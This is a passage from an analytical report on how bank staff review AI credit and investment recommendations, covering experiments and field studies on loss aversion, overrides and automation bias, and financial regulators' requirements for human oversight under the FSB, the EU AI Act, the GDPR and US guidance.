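Some reluctance to overrule the AI may come only from the effort involved, such as filling in a form. McLaughlin and Spiess show that someone who fears making a mistake will still overrule the AI when she is certain it is wrong, but someone avoiding the form may not. To distinguish the two, a bank could include some files where any competent officer would be certain the AI is wrong. If officers notice these errors and still accept the AI's output, the form is a more likely cause than loss aversion.

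McLaughlin and Spiess have also run an online experiment on how to design recommendations, but it did not measure loss aversion. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024), participants decided whether to hire each of 25 fictitious applicants. They knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had data only on the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, so participants needed help only with applicants for sales and communications.

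One version of the algorithm recommended hiring if at least half of all applicants with that personality type were good. Another left the engineers out of the calculation, which changed its advice for one of the five types. Participants did better with recommendations aimed at the applicants they were unsure about, and with the best design they beat both unassisted people and the algorithm alone. This fits the prediction that recommendations have little influence on people who are certain, but people who treat a recommendation only as information would also ignore it when they already know the answer.

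### Mistakes the bank never sees

Loan officers are blamed more for approving a loan that defaults than for turning away a good borrower, because the bank sees only the default. Suppose an officer approves 100 loans like the one in the example, each against the AI's advice. She earns the bank about £440,000, but around eight borrowers default, and each of those files shows that she overruled the tool. A colleague who follows the AI and declines all 100 has no defaults to explain, and nobody finds out that about 92 of the borrowers would have repaid.

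If officers fear blame only for mistakes that others can see, they will follow the AI too often when it recommends declining, but not when it recommends approving. In the loan example, the highest risk they would accept when the AI recommends approving would fall from 27.3% back to 14.3%. Loss-averse officers would follow both kinds of recommendation too often, although the effect may be weaker for approvals, since forgoing a profit often hurts less than losing the same amount.

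Declining is not always the safer choice for an officer. A relationship manager with a sales target may have to explain every customer she loses, as the officer in the furniture-maker example feared. The bank therefore has to find out which mistakes its staff have to justify in practice.

The missing outcomes also distort the bank's view of overrides. A manager who counts only bad loans will see eight failures from overruling the AI and none from following it. He may then discourage overrides that were earning the bank money. Credit records can supply some of the missing outcomes if they show how declined applicants repaid other lenders, but those applicants may have borrowed different amounts on different terms.

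### When accepting the AI feels like the risk

Some reviewers feel they have to justify following the AI rather than overruling it. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorise images using AI recommendations. A human-resources specialist would evaluate their work, and the top performers could win better-paid contracts. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, freelancers used it less and performed worse. They feared that relying on it would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement.

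*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) found that participants in an online experiment disregarded AI advice and did worse because they cared how others saw them, even though those opinions had no effect on their pay. If a bank finds that staff behave differently when managers are watching, it should not assume that they fear for their jobs.

Regret can have a similar effect. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) reports that people feel more regret when they rely on AI than when they rely on human advice, and that going against what others do makes regret worse. A reviewer in a team that distrusts its AI tool may therefore feel safer rejecting the tool's advice.

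The same arithmetic can describe this behaviour if the reference point is the reviewer's own first decision. Suppose an officer initially decides to decline a loan, then sees the AI recommend approval and lowers her estimate of the risk to 8%. With a λ of 2.25, approving the loan against her first decision again feels worth −£1,600, so loss aversion leads her to under-rely on the AI and turn away a good borrower. This is a weakness in the theory, because it can explain both accepting and rejecting the AI's advice unless the researcher sets the reference point in advance.

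None of these studies measured loss aversion among loan officers, underwriters or investment staff. The 2.25 in the loan example comes from choices between gambles and should not be used as an estimate for bank staff. A bank could run its own test on closed files. It would show all officers the same AI estimate of default risk but use a stricter cut-off for some of them, so that the same file is marked "approve" for one officer and "decline" for another. Each officer would record her own estimate of the risk before her decision, since an officer who has already declined a loan may overstate its risk to justify herself. If the officers' estimates matched but their decisions followed the label, the label would have changed how much risk officers were willing to take. Repeating the test with anonymous decisions would show how much of the effect depends on being watched.

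## Field evidence from lending and investment advice

In experiments, a person and an AI usually don't decide better together than the better of the two would alone, though a firm that keeps a reviewer hopes they will. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with an AI did better than people without one, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly from tasks that involved making a decision. Combining the two tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do harm when the AI was more accurate. The Joint Research Centre's lending and hiring experiment fits this pattern, since both of its AIs would have chosen better without the reviewers.

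Unlike people in many of these experiments, bank staff may be able to get information that the model lacks. A loan officer can ask the owner of the furniture business why sales fell in March. Economists call what she learns soft information, meaning facts and impressions that are hard to record as data, such as an owner's plans or reputation. Field studies can test whether this information is enough to make her changes to the AI's recommendation worthwhile.

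### Replacing the underwriter altogether

The largest randomised comparison comes from car loans in the United States. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied a top-ten car lender that buys loans from more than 4,000 dealers. In 2013 the lender introduced an automated system and began randomly assigning each application to the system or a human underwriter. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans.

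The automated system's loans had a profit rate 2.7 percentage points above the underwriters' 26.4%, a relative gain of 10.2%. They were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a relative reduction of 6.8%. Their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher on average.

The system's lead over people was larger on difficult files. It was about 4.1 points among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores and 1.9 points among the quarter with the highest. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* describes people and the system as performing similarly on simple, low-risk loans.

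Some of the underwriters' losses came from their incentives. The lender competed with others for each loan, and it required an exception and a higher rate when a high-risk borrower wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters who wanted to win business therefore had reason to favour risky borrowers just under that threshold. Among loans just below 125%, the default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower for the automated system than for the underwriters.

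Most of the loans were still running when Jansen and colleagues calculated profit, so they used a model to predict the remaining defaults. That probably matters little, because the gap was still 2.5 points among the 18,887 loans they could follow to the end. Measuring profit per loan is a bigger problem, because the system's higher interest rates may have driven away some customers. If it had made 9% fewer loans of the same size, the lender's total profit from the two methods would have been about equal.

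The underwriters in this experiment also never saw the system's recommendations. An automated system that beats an unaided underwriter might still do worse than an underwriter who can see and correct its output.

### Trade creditors with a slider

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested what happens when lenders get more freedom to depart from a recommendation. They studied 428 trade creditors, companies that supply goods and let business customers pay later. All used Credit2B, a platform whose AI model recommends a credit limit for each customer. On 30 November 2018, a random half of the lenders received a slider that started at the recommended limit, which they could move up or down to reflect what they knew about the customer.

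The suppliers could already depart from the recommendation to some extent, and their actual lending differed from it by 62% on average. But many needed a manager's approval to do so, or had to file the platform's report with each decision. Moving the slider changed the report itself. After the launch, the gap between recommended and actual lending grew by 18% more among suppliers who had the slider than among those without it. Suppliers with the slider made small cuts for many customers and large increases for a few, without lending more in total.

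Late payments by customers then fell by 13% more for suppliers with the slider than for those without it, and the customers' scores from Experian, a separate credit agency, rose by 2 to 3 points more on a 100-point scale. These gains came almost entirely from customers that were private companies with no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private companies that used social media. The likely reason is that suppliers had information about obscure customers that was unavailable to the model.

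Results were worse for customers with many competing suppliers. Payments to the suppliers with sliders deteriorated, and their customers' credit scores fell by 1.2 points more than those of the other suppliers' customers. The suppliers with sliders may have accepted the risk to win sales, since their total orders rose by 68% more than the other suppliers' orders. Under a model that predicts only late payment, such a decision would count as a mistake even if it was profitable. But the order figures cover each supplier's whole business, so they can't show whether the risky customers placed the extra orders.

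The researchers had only two months of results and did not register their customer subgroups in advance. The platform did not record slider movements, so the researchers had to infer slider use from the amounts lent. Suppliers who got the slider also got an email and a webinar telling them to use their private knowledge, which may account for part of the effect. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

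The slider started at the AI's figure. Starting it elsewhere for some suppliers, while still showing the recommendation, would have tested whether the starting point had an anchoring effect.

### Overruling the AI on the right files

Neither study shows how a reviewer should decide when to overrule the AI. If wrong approvals and wrong refusals cost the same, overriding approve-or-decline decisions helps only if the reviewer is right on more than half of the files she overrides. Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 files. A reviewer who overrules it on 40 files and is right on 28 of them raises the number of correct decisions to 916. A colleague who overrules it on 150 files and is right on 45 lowers the number to 840, even though he corrects more of the AI's mistakes.

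*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on loan applications. Evaluators first decided alone, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. The final decisions were better than those the evaluators or the algorithm made alone.

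Evaluators were more likely to reject an algorithm's recommendation when the reasons listed for it pointed the other way, and they were more often right to do so. For example, an algorithm might recommend declining an applicant while listing steady income and a clean repayment record among its main reasons. Other differences between how the evaluators and the algorithm reached decisions led to more disagreement without improving the results.

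Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. The main benefit was fewer refusals of applicants who would have repaid, without a significant rise in bad approvals. The article introduces the study as evidence for encouraging officers to question the AI. This overstates the study, because when asked how he had encouraged disagreement, Lu described showing some evaluators the algorithm's reasons.

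According to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, a page of summaries of Lu's research, showing evaluators the machine's reasons increased the benefit of collaboration when they had rich information and reduced it when they had little. Similarly, in a related microloan experiment reported in *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025), evaluators reduced defaults when they had both extra information and explanations, but added nothing to the machine's decisions when they had only one of the two. A plausible explanation is that reasons are useful to reviewers who can check them against the file, but merely persuade those who can't. The two studies share authors and a type of lending, so a bank should want to see the result repeated elsewhere.

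Other evidence on overrides is less favourable. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites earlier research in which most lenders' overrides were either no better than random or systematically favoured already advantaged groups. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examined bank managers who could adjust the credit ratings a scorecard gave borrowers. Their final ratings often differed substantially from the scorecard's, yet fairly simple machine-learning models could reproduce them with more than 95% accuracy. If overrides are that predictable, a bank could build much of the managers' judgement into the model, but it should first check whether their changes improved the ratings.

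### Loan officers who set the final terms

The most detailed evidence on reviewers in lending comes from a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province. From 2021 to mid-2023, its AI made every decision. The company then brought loan officers back, partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited how much more the AI could charge risky borrowers. It also wanted to reach more small businesses, for which soft information probably matters more. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

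The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve an application, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. The company randomly assigns each application to an officer. The officer meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the colleague who took the application, then sets the final terms and writes down the reasons.

These officers departed from the AI's recommendations. The AI had recommended declining 61% of the loans in the sample. On average, the officers set a credit limit of ¥161,846 where the AI suggested ¥126,947, charged 14.5% interest where it suggested 18.2%, and gave borrowers eight months longer to repay than it suggested.

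To measure what the officers added, Chen and colleagues compared each loan's actual profit with an estimate of what it would have earned on the AI's terms. Profit is the present value of everything the borrower pays, including money recovered after a default, minus the amount lent. They illustrate the method with a loan on which the officer doubled the AI's limit and the borrower drew half of the money:

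| | Officer's terms (actual) | AI's terms (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | ¥200,000 | ¥100,000 |
| Annual interest rate | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| Amount borrowed | ¥100,000 | ¥50,000 |
| Profit | ¥5,933 | ¥3,491 |
| Profit per ¥100 borrowed | ¥5.93 | ¥6.98 |

Because the AI's limit was half the officer's, the researchers assumed that the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid half as much principal on each date. They then recalculated the interest at the AI's rate. The officer's contribution is the difference in profit divided by the amount actually lent:

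(5,933 − 3,491) / 100,000 = 2.44%

Across all the loans, the officers' terms earned an average of ¥13,153 per loan, while the AI's would have earned ¥12,109. The officers' changes added an average of only 0.21% of the amount lent, and they reduced profit on about 43% of loans.

### What the profit measure rewards

In the worked example, the officer's terms earn less per yuan than the AI's but more in total, because the loan is twice as large. The officers' terms also earned less per yuan on average, with limits 27% higher than the AI's but profit only 9% higher. If the company has a fixed amount to lend, it could have lent the extra ¥50,000 in the example to another borrower, and the officer's contribution might disappear. The calculation accounts for the cost of funds only by discounting payments at the interbank lending rate.

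The difference between the officer's limit and the AI's seems to matter a great deal. It accounted for 37% of the variation in measured contributions in a statistical model that also allowed for the month, the borrower's industry and the officer. When Chen and colleagues instead assumed that borrowers would have drawn the same amount under either limit, up to the AI's maximum, many of their results weakened or disappeared. They consider this assumption unrealistic.

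*The Value of Man in AI + Man* also assumes that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would have defaulted on the AI's terms. Liu, who studied lending decisions at another Chinese lender, calls this the most troubling part of the method in a discussion of the paper. An officer does the most damage by granting a loan so large that the borrower can't repay it. Assuming that the borrower would also have defaulted on the AI's smaller loan hides much of that damage.

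The problem is especially serious for the 61% of loans that the AI would have declined. For these, Chen and colleagues assumed that the company would have lent the AI's suggested amount to somebody else at the average rate. But they still used the actual borrower's repayment record, so their estimate excludes the benefit of recognising a bad borrower. They reply that the company almost always recovers its principal, and that their main conclusions held when they excluded the 16% of loans on which a payment had been more than ten days late. But this also removes the cases in which the AI's warnings would have been most useful.

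The average gain of 0.21% is therefore weak evidence that the officers improved on the AI. Comparisons between kinds of loan are more informative, as long as the errors in the profit estimate are the same for each kind.

### Soft information, personal ties and fatigue

Chen and colleagues looked for soft information in the officers' written reasons. Research assistants sorted 2,000 comments by topic, and a language model trained on their work sorted the rest. One officer wrote that the borrower's son supported the business and might help repay the loan. Another explained that debts had risen because of a family home renovation, which was now finished.

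The researchers then looked for circumstances likely to distort an officer's judgement. The table shows how much the officers' contribution differed between loans with and without each circumstance. A figure of +0.46 means an extra ¥460 on a loan of ¥100,000.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in contribution (% of amount lent) |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft information** | | |
| Long comment | 25% | +0.37 |
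| Comment on business prospects | 14% | +0.22 |
| Comment on family support | 13% | +0.46 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 34% | +0.22 |
| **Ties and incentives** | | |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5% | −1.00 |
| Application handled in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 |
| Officer behind the usual pace that day | 41% | −0.70 |
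| **Algorithm aversion** | | |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.47 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | 18% | −0.48 |
| **Fatigue** | | |
| Approval in the two busiest hours | 26% | −0.23 |
| Approval just before or after a holiday | 5% | −0.39 |

The losses in the table are mostly larger than the gains. But the twelve circumstances, together with the month, industry and officer, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in contributions, so a bank could not use them to predict which individual decisions will go wrong.

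It is also doubtful whether each circumstance measures what its label suggests, and the evidence for algorithm aversion is the weakest in this respect. It relies on whether the borrower has other loans, which is a fact about the borrower rather than the officer. Chen and colleagues argue that the AI is better at such complicated cases, so an officer who still changes its terms as much as usual must be discounting its advice. But an officer who trusts the AI completely might also do badly on complicated files, as the car lender's underwriters did without seeing any recommendation. To show aversion, the researchers would have to find that officers moved further from the AI's terms on these loans than its accuracy justified.

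Asking for a business licence or bank statement that the AI has already processed is an even more ambiguous sign. The officer may distrust the AI, or she may be doing the kind of checking that a bank wants from a reviewer. The effect shrank to −0.20 and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers considered all the circumstances together. Some aversion probably existed, since one officer told them that with over ten years of experience "we have better judgement than the model." The researchers also suggest that officers may change the AI's terms to prove their own worth and keep their jobs.

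Shared origin looks like better evidence of favouritism because the company assigns applications at random, so officers can't choose applicants who share their origin. However, the analysis did not adjust for the borrower's province, and the officers' terms may work less well for borrowers from some provinces. The result also disappeared in an alternative analysis that predicted actual profit from the AI's estimated profit, while the effects of remote areas and slow days remained.

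The two measures of fatigue are indirect. An officer may make worse decisions at 10 a.m. because she is rushed rather than tired. She may also fall behind the usual pace because the morning's files were hard, and the hard files, rather than pressure to catch up, would then mostly explain her poor results.

The comments are weak evidence for a different reason. Officers wrote them to justify loans they had decided to approve, so a favourable remark about the borrower's son may have been a reason for the decision or a justification found afterwards. An officer who wants to grant a large limit also has reason to write more, and the profit measure tends to be higher for large limits. What borrowers say may also become less useful as more of them get help from AI. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* describes an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications.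 When 15% to 30% of applicants had used a language model to write their applications, evaluators approved more good borrowers without an increase in defaults. At 60% to 75%, the applications looked alike, evaluators put in less effort and their decisions got worse. Loan officers who talk to applicants may be less affected than those who only read the applications.

### The applications that officers refused

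Every loan in the Chinese study is one that an officer approved. Chen and colleagues explain that privacy law prevents the company from keeping records of rejected applications. The study therefore covers two of the four possible combinations:

| | Officer approved | Officer refused |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended approval | Included | Missing |
| AI recommended refusal | Included | Missing |

Applications that both the officers and the AI rejected can't affect the average difference between the two. The other missing applications matter more, because they include good borrowers whom officers turned away against the AI's advice. The company told the researchers that officers rarely overrule the AI in this way, but there are no figures. Liu suggests that the concern would be small if such refusals made up less than 5% of the relevant applications, and serious if they made up 20% to 30%.

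The gap probably makes soft information look more valuable than it is. If officers approve doubtful applicants only when the conversation goes especially well, loans with favourable comments will perform well partly because the officers were selective. According to Liu, the error may go the other way for personal ties, so their true cost could be higher than the study found.

The direction is unclear for algorithm aversion. An officer who distrusts the AI can approve applicants it would decline or decline applicants it would approve, and the sample contains only the first kind of mistake. Liu proposes repeating the analysis on loans that both the officer and the AI approved, where the officer changed only the terms. He also suggests comparing applications just above and below the AI's approval threshold, and estimating how the chance of late payment changes with a loan's size and price, which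 would replace the assumption that the same borrowers default whatever the terms.

### When the lender began to evaluate loan quality

Until the middle of 2024 the company had no formal policy for evaluating its officers, and the number of loans approved was an important target. A screen in the meeting room showed everyone's progress in real time. On 1 July the company began giving equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on loans approved in the previous 12 months. Chen and colleagues compared the officers' contributions before and after the change:

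| Circumstance | January–June 2024 | July–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on business prospects | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Comment on family support | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Application handled in a remote area | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer behind the usual pace that day | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | −0.35 | −0.74 |
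| Approval in the two busiest hours | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Approval just before or after a holiday | −0.22 | −0.85 |

Soft information became more valuable, and the losses linked to shared origin and remote areas mostly disappeared, as one would expect if officers had previously approved weak applications with little scrutiny and now had a reason to examine them more closely. But the losses from slow days, complicated borrowers and busy hours grew. The changes for comments on business prospects and for document requests were only marginally significant, and the change around holidays was not significant.

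Chen and colleagues conclude that loan officers relied less on the AI once their pay depended on loan quality. This would be surprising if fear of blame makes staff follow recommendations, as it seems to have done among bail judges. Officers might instead trust their own judgement more when the outcome matters to them. However, the table shows profit, not how far officers departed from the AI's recommendations.

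Caution could also produce these figures. An officer who became worried after July about borrowers with other debts might have cut their limits, which would lower her earnings by the study's measure. Even if the smaller loan prevented a default, the calculation would still count the AI's larger loan as one that did not default. A sensible response to the new policy could therefore look like worsening algorithm aversion.

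It is hard to be sure that the policy caused any of these changes, because all the officers came under it on the same day, which left no comparison group. At about the same time, the company separated the department that approves loans from the one that finds customers. The two had shared a manager, and separating them might alone have reduced the pressure to approve weak applications. The researchers also excluded loans with any balance not yet due, so the later months contain fewer loans, and perhaps a larger share that borrowers repaid quickly.

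### Advice from a banker and an AI

An adviser who reviews an investment recommendation may make it more accurate, and her involvement may also make the customer more willing to follow it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested both effects at a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans.

In the first stage, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans drawn from a set of 24 past loans, balanced between defaults and non-defaults. They recommended whether to invest, then saw an AI's risk rating and could change their recommendation. They earned money for being right. The bankers moved toward the AI's ratings but kept some views of their own, and their final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time.

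Advice given with the bankers' involvement was 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's own, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few bankers, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2. The bankers saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI and never met the borrowers, so they had no soft information to add.

In the second stage, the researchers recruited 137 customers at two branches and analysed the decisions of 130. Each customer received €100 for each of ten loans and decided whether to invest it, first alone and then with advice. The researchers told a random third that the advice came from an AI and another third that it came from a banker working with an AI. The rest received the same joint advice but heard only about the banker.

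On the four loans where the AI's advice and the joint advice from the banker and AI were identical, customers followed the advice 79% of the time when they knew a banker was involved, and 68% when they thought it came from the AI alone. They followed it about as often whether or not they knew the banker had used an AI. Yang and colleagues conclude from this and a later online experiment that customers followed the advice more often with a banker involved because they felt more comfortable, rather than because they expected the advice to be more accurate.

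Customers earned more by following the advice. The AI's recommendations and the joint recommendations were each right on seven of the ten loans. They differed on two, so the bankers' involvement corrected one mistake and introduced another. With a worse AI, the same reassurance would have led customers to lose more money. A bank that advertises human involvement should therefore check whether its advisers catch errors, because customers may trust the advice more even if the advisers catch none.

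The experiment was small, and the descriptions of the advisers differed in other ways besides whether a banker was involved. For example, customers learned how accurate the AI was but not how accurate the banker was alone. The joint advice was also the most common answer among the bankers who had assessed each loan, so it varied much less than advice from a single adviser would.

### Looking for the four biases

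None of these studies isolates anchoring, confirmation bias, availability bias or loss aversion. The German bankers moved toward the AI's ratings, but they may have been learning from them rather than anchoring on them. Chinese officers may have favoured borrowers from their own province, but this is confirmation bias only if they also read the evidence one-sidedly. Fatigue is not itself one of these biases, though it might strengthen several of them. The July 2024 policy changed the consequences of a default for the officer, which could affect decisions even if officers were not loss-averse.

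A field experiment on anchoring has to vary the AI's score while keeping the case the same, but deliberately showing a reviewer a worse score than the applicant deserves would be unfair. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a way to avoid this, which its researchers used with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two equally defensible models can score the same applicant differently, so a reviewer can be shown one of the two scores at random. Some applicants get the more favourable score, but every score comes from a defensible model. A lender with two validated credit models could do the same. By comparing approvals with the scores officers were shown, it could measure how much the score influenced decisions, but it would still have to judge how much influence was reasonable.

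Most studies of other financial staff did not test how well people review AI output. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) in which human analysts' forecasts helped an AI most with companies that were financially distressed, had volatile earnings or depended on intangible assets. The AI made the final forecast, so a bank can learn from the study where people know something useful, but not whether they would use it well as reviewers. Hirshleifer and colleagues (2019) found that analysts' forecasts became less accurate as their work accumulated through the day. This supports the idea that fatigue matters, although those analysts were not reviewing AI output.

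In a more direct test, Commerford and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a company's own estimate. They told some auditors that the evidence came from their firm's AI and others that it came from a human specialist. Those who were told it came from the AI proposed smaller corrections. Since the evidence was otherwise the same, this points to algorithm aversion, though in an experiment and not in real audits.

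None of the field studies covers investigators who review fraud or money-laundering alerts, and the lending results may not apply to them. Loan officers seem to add the most value when they learn something from the borrower that isn't in the model's data. A money-laundering investigator often can't have that conversation, because many countries make it an offence to tip off a customer about a suspicion.

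## What financial regulators require of human review

The field studies measured whether reviewers make better decisions than the AI would alone. Regulators mostly check whether the reviewer understands the AI's output and has the information, time and authority to reject it, which is easier to inspect. A loan officer can meet all of those conditions and still anchor on the AI's figure, so a bank may satisfy its regulator with a review that catches few errors.

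Much of what regulators have published about human review is guidance rather than binding law. The binding rules include the EU's AI Act, the EU and UK rules on automated decisions, and the American rules on explaining a refusal of credit. A supervisor can draw on guidance when inspecting a bank, but usually has to find a breach of a binding rule before it can act.

### Six forms of human oversight

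The Financial Stability Board gives the fullest vocabulary for human oversight. Its twelve practices bind nobody, and it describes them as a menu for firms to choose from. The June 2026 draft lists six common forms:

| Form | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision the AI makes | Approving a health insurance claim |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | Taking over from a chatbot when a customer gets frustrated |
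| AI-in-the-loop | Stay in control while AI helps with monitoring | Responding to automated alerts |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits | Overseeing AI agents |
| Kill switch | Halt the AI or restrict what it does | Disabling algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Hear customers' appeals | Reconsidering a refused loan |

The officer who sets the furniture maker's limit is a human in the loop, because the bank lends nothing until she approves. An investigator who works through money-laundering alerts is closer to AI-in-the-loop, because the AI chooses which payments the investigator sees. A bank that calls both jobs "human review" will overstate its protection against suspicious payments that the system never flagged.

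The draft describes oversight as meaningful when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Regulators mention incentive less often than the other two, but it can matter as much. The officer who noticed that the furniture maker's sales included an insurance payout, and signed anyway, had the ability and authority to intervene but lacked the incentive.

The Board also wants firms to prevent automation bias, partly by rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions. That could help an officer who is careless or afraid of blame, but it would do less for one whose own estimate has already moved toward the AI's figure, because she believes her estimate is right. The draft also suggests having the tool display a confidence level for each output, which would at least give her a reason to reconsider it.

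The Board published its final report on 15 October 2026. The main changes concern AI agents, according to the Reuters story *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, carried by CNA. The Board now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses, and it wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. For example, a bank could require approval for any payment above £10,000. Without a fixed trigger, the agent might have to decide which cases are risky enough to need human review, even though the review is meant to check the agent's judgement.

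The Board also dropped its advice that firms adapt personnel processes to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final report instead warns that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's behaviour can change when it gets new tools or prompts. This is a good reason to drop the comparison, because a manager can reasonably check an employee less closely after a year of good work, but an agent's past work may be a poor guide to what it will do after an update.

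Other parts of the practice stayed much the same. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, reports that the final version still bases the level of oversight on how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act is the clearest example of a law mentioning a reviewer's bias. It applies to high-risk systems and mainly addresses the companies that develop them. They must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable those people to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

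Requiring reviewers to be aware of automation bias is a modest demand. In the Joint Research Centre's lending and hiring experiment, reviewers who read that their AI could lead them to discriminate followed its recommendations as often as other reviewers followed those of a fair AI. This gives banks reason to doubt that an on-screen warning will change much, although the experiment did not test training about automation bias.

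Article 26 sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. A bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. The Act lets banks meet some of the monitoring and record-keeping duties through the governance rules they already follow.

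The Act treats AI as high-risk if it assesses individuals' creditworthiness, or if it assesses risk and sets prices for their life and health insurance. It makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Because these rules cover individuals, the furniture maker's loan would fall outside them if the business is a company, but probably inside them if the owner is a sole trader, even though the officer and the tool do the same work in both cases.

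These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments to the Act that year moved the date for credit scoring and the other listed uses to 2 December 2027. A bank that breaches its duties as a deployer could then be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Banking Authority, which writes common guidelines for EU bank supervisors, compared the Act with existing banking and payments law in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. For 2026 and 2027, it planned to help bank supervisors work with the authorities that enforce the Act. Its existing guidelines on granting loans, which have applied since June 2021, also cover loans to companies. Under these guidelines, banks that use automated models in credit decisions should understand the models' limits and have procedures for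 overrides and for escalating difficult cases.

Insurers and investment firms have separate guidance, which creates no new law, for uses that the Act does not class as high-risk. The EU's insurance authority included human oversight in an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. The EU's securities authority warned investment firms in May 2024 that they and their clients might rely on AI too much.

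### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. A firm may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

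Under guidance from the EU's data-protection authorities, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR merely by having an officer sign every refusal. The officer's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the officer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned the German credit bureau SCHUFA, which had given a lender a poor score for someone who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

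The ruling closes a gap. If only the lender's decision counted, an applicant could ask the lender how the bureau calculated the score, but the lender would not know. The bureau would have no duty to explain because it had not made a decision.

It is less clear how a bank should show that its officers do not draw strongly on a score. Suppose officers refuse 95% of low-scoring applicants. The score has little influence if they would have refused 93% without seeing it, but a lot if they would have refused 60%. The German court described how often refusals followed low scores, but that rate is the same in both cases. A bank that wants to defend its officers' independence therefore needs to compare their decisions with ones made without the score, which is also the baseline researchers use to measure reliance.

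A revised EU consumer-credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, adds a more specific right. When a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for a person to explain it and to review both the assessment and the decision.

### The United States: two frameworks for one loan file

American banking agencies have split their guidance on AI between two documents. The earlier one is *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It announced guidance that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued together on 17 April 2026 to replace their 2011 guidance.

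Model risk management is a financial firm's system for validating, approving, monitoring and limiting the models it uses. The agencies expect the new guidance on this to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance covers testing, validation, monitoring, and clear roles and responsibilities. However, it sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

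The guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. In the furniture maker's file, it covers the statistical model that estimates what the business can repay but not the language model that writes the paragraph of reasons, although the officer reads both on the same screen and the paragraph may be what persuades her. The agencies said in an OCC news release (2026) that they would ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

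The OCC addressed those kinds of AI on 4 November 2026 in a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI. The framework groups sixteen areas of control under six headings and asks examiners to judge a system by the possible consequences of failure rather than its technical sophistication. In its example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. The OCC used AI to prepare the framework and says that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

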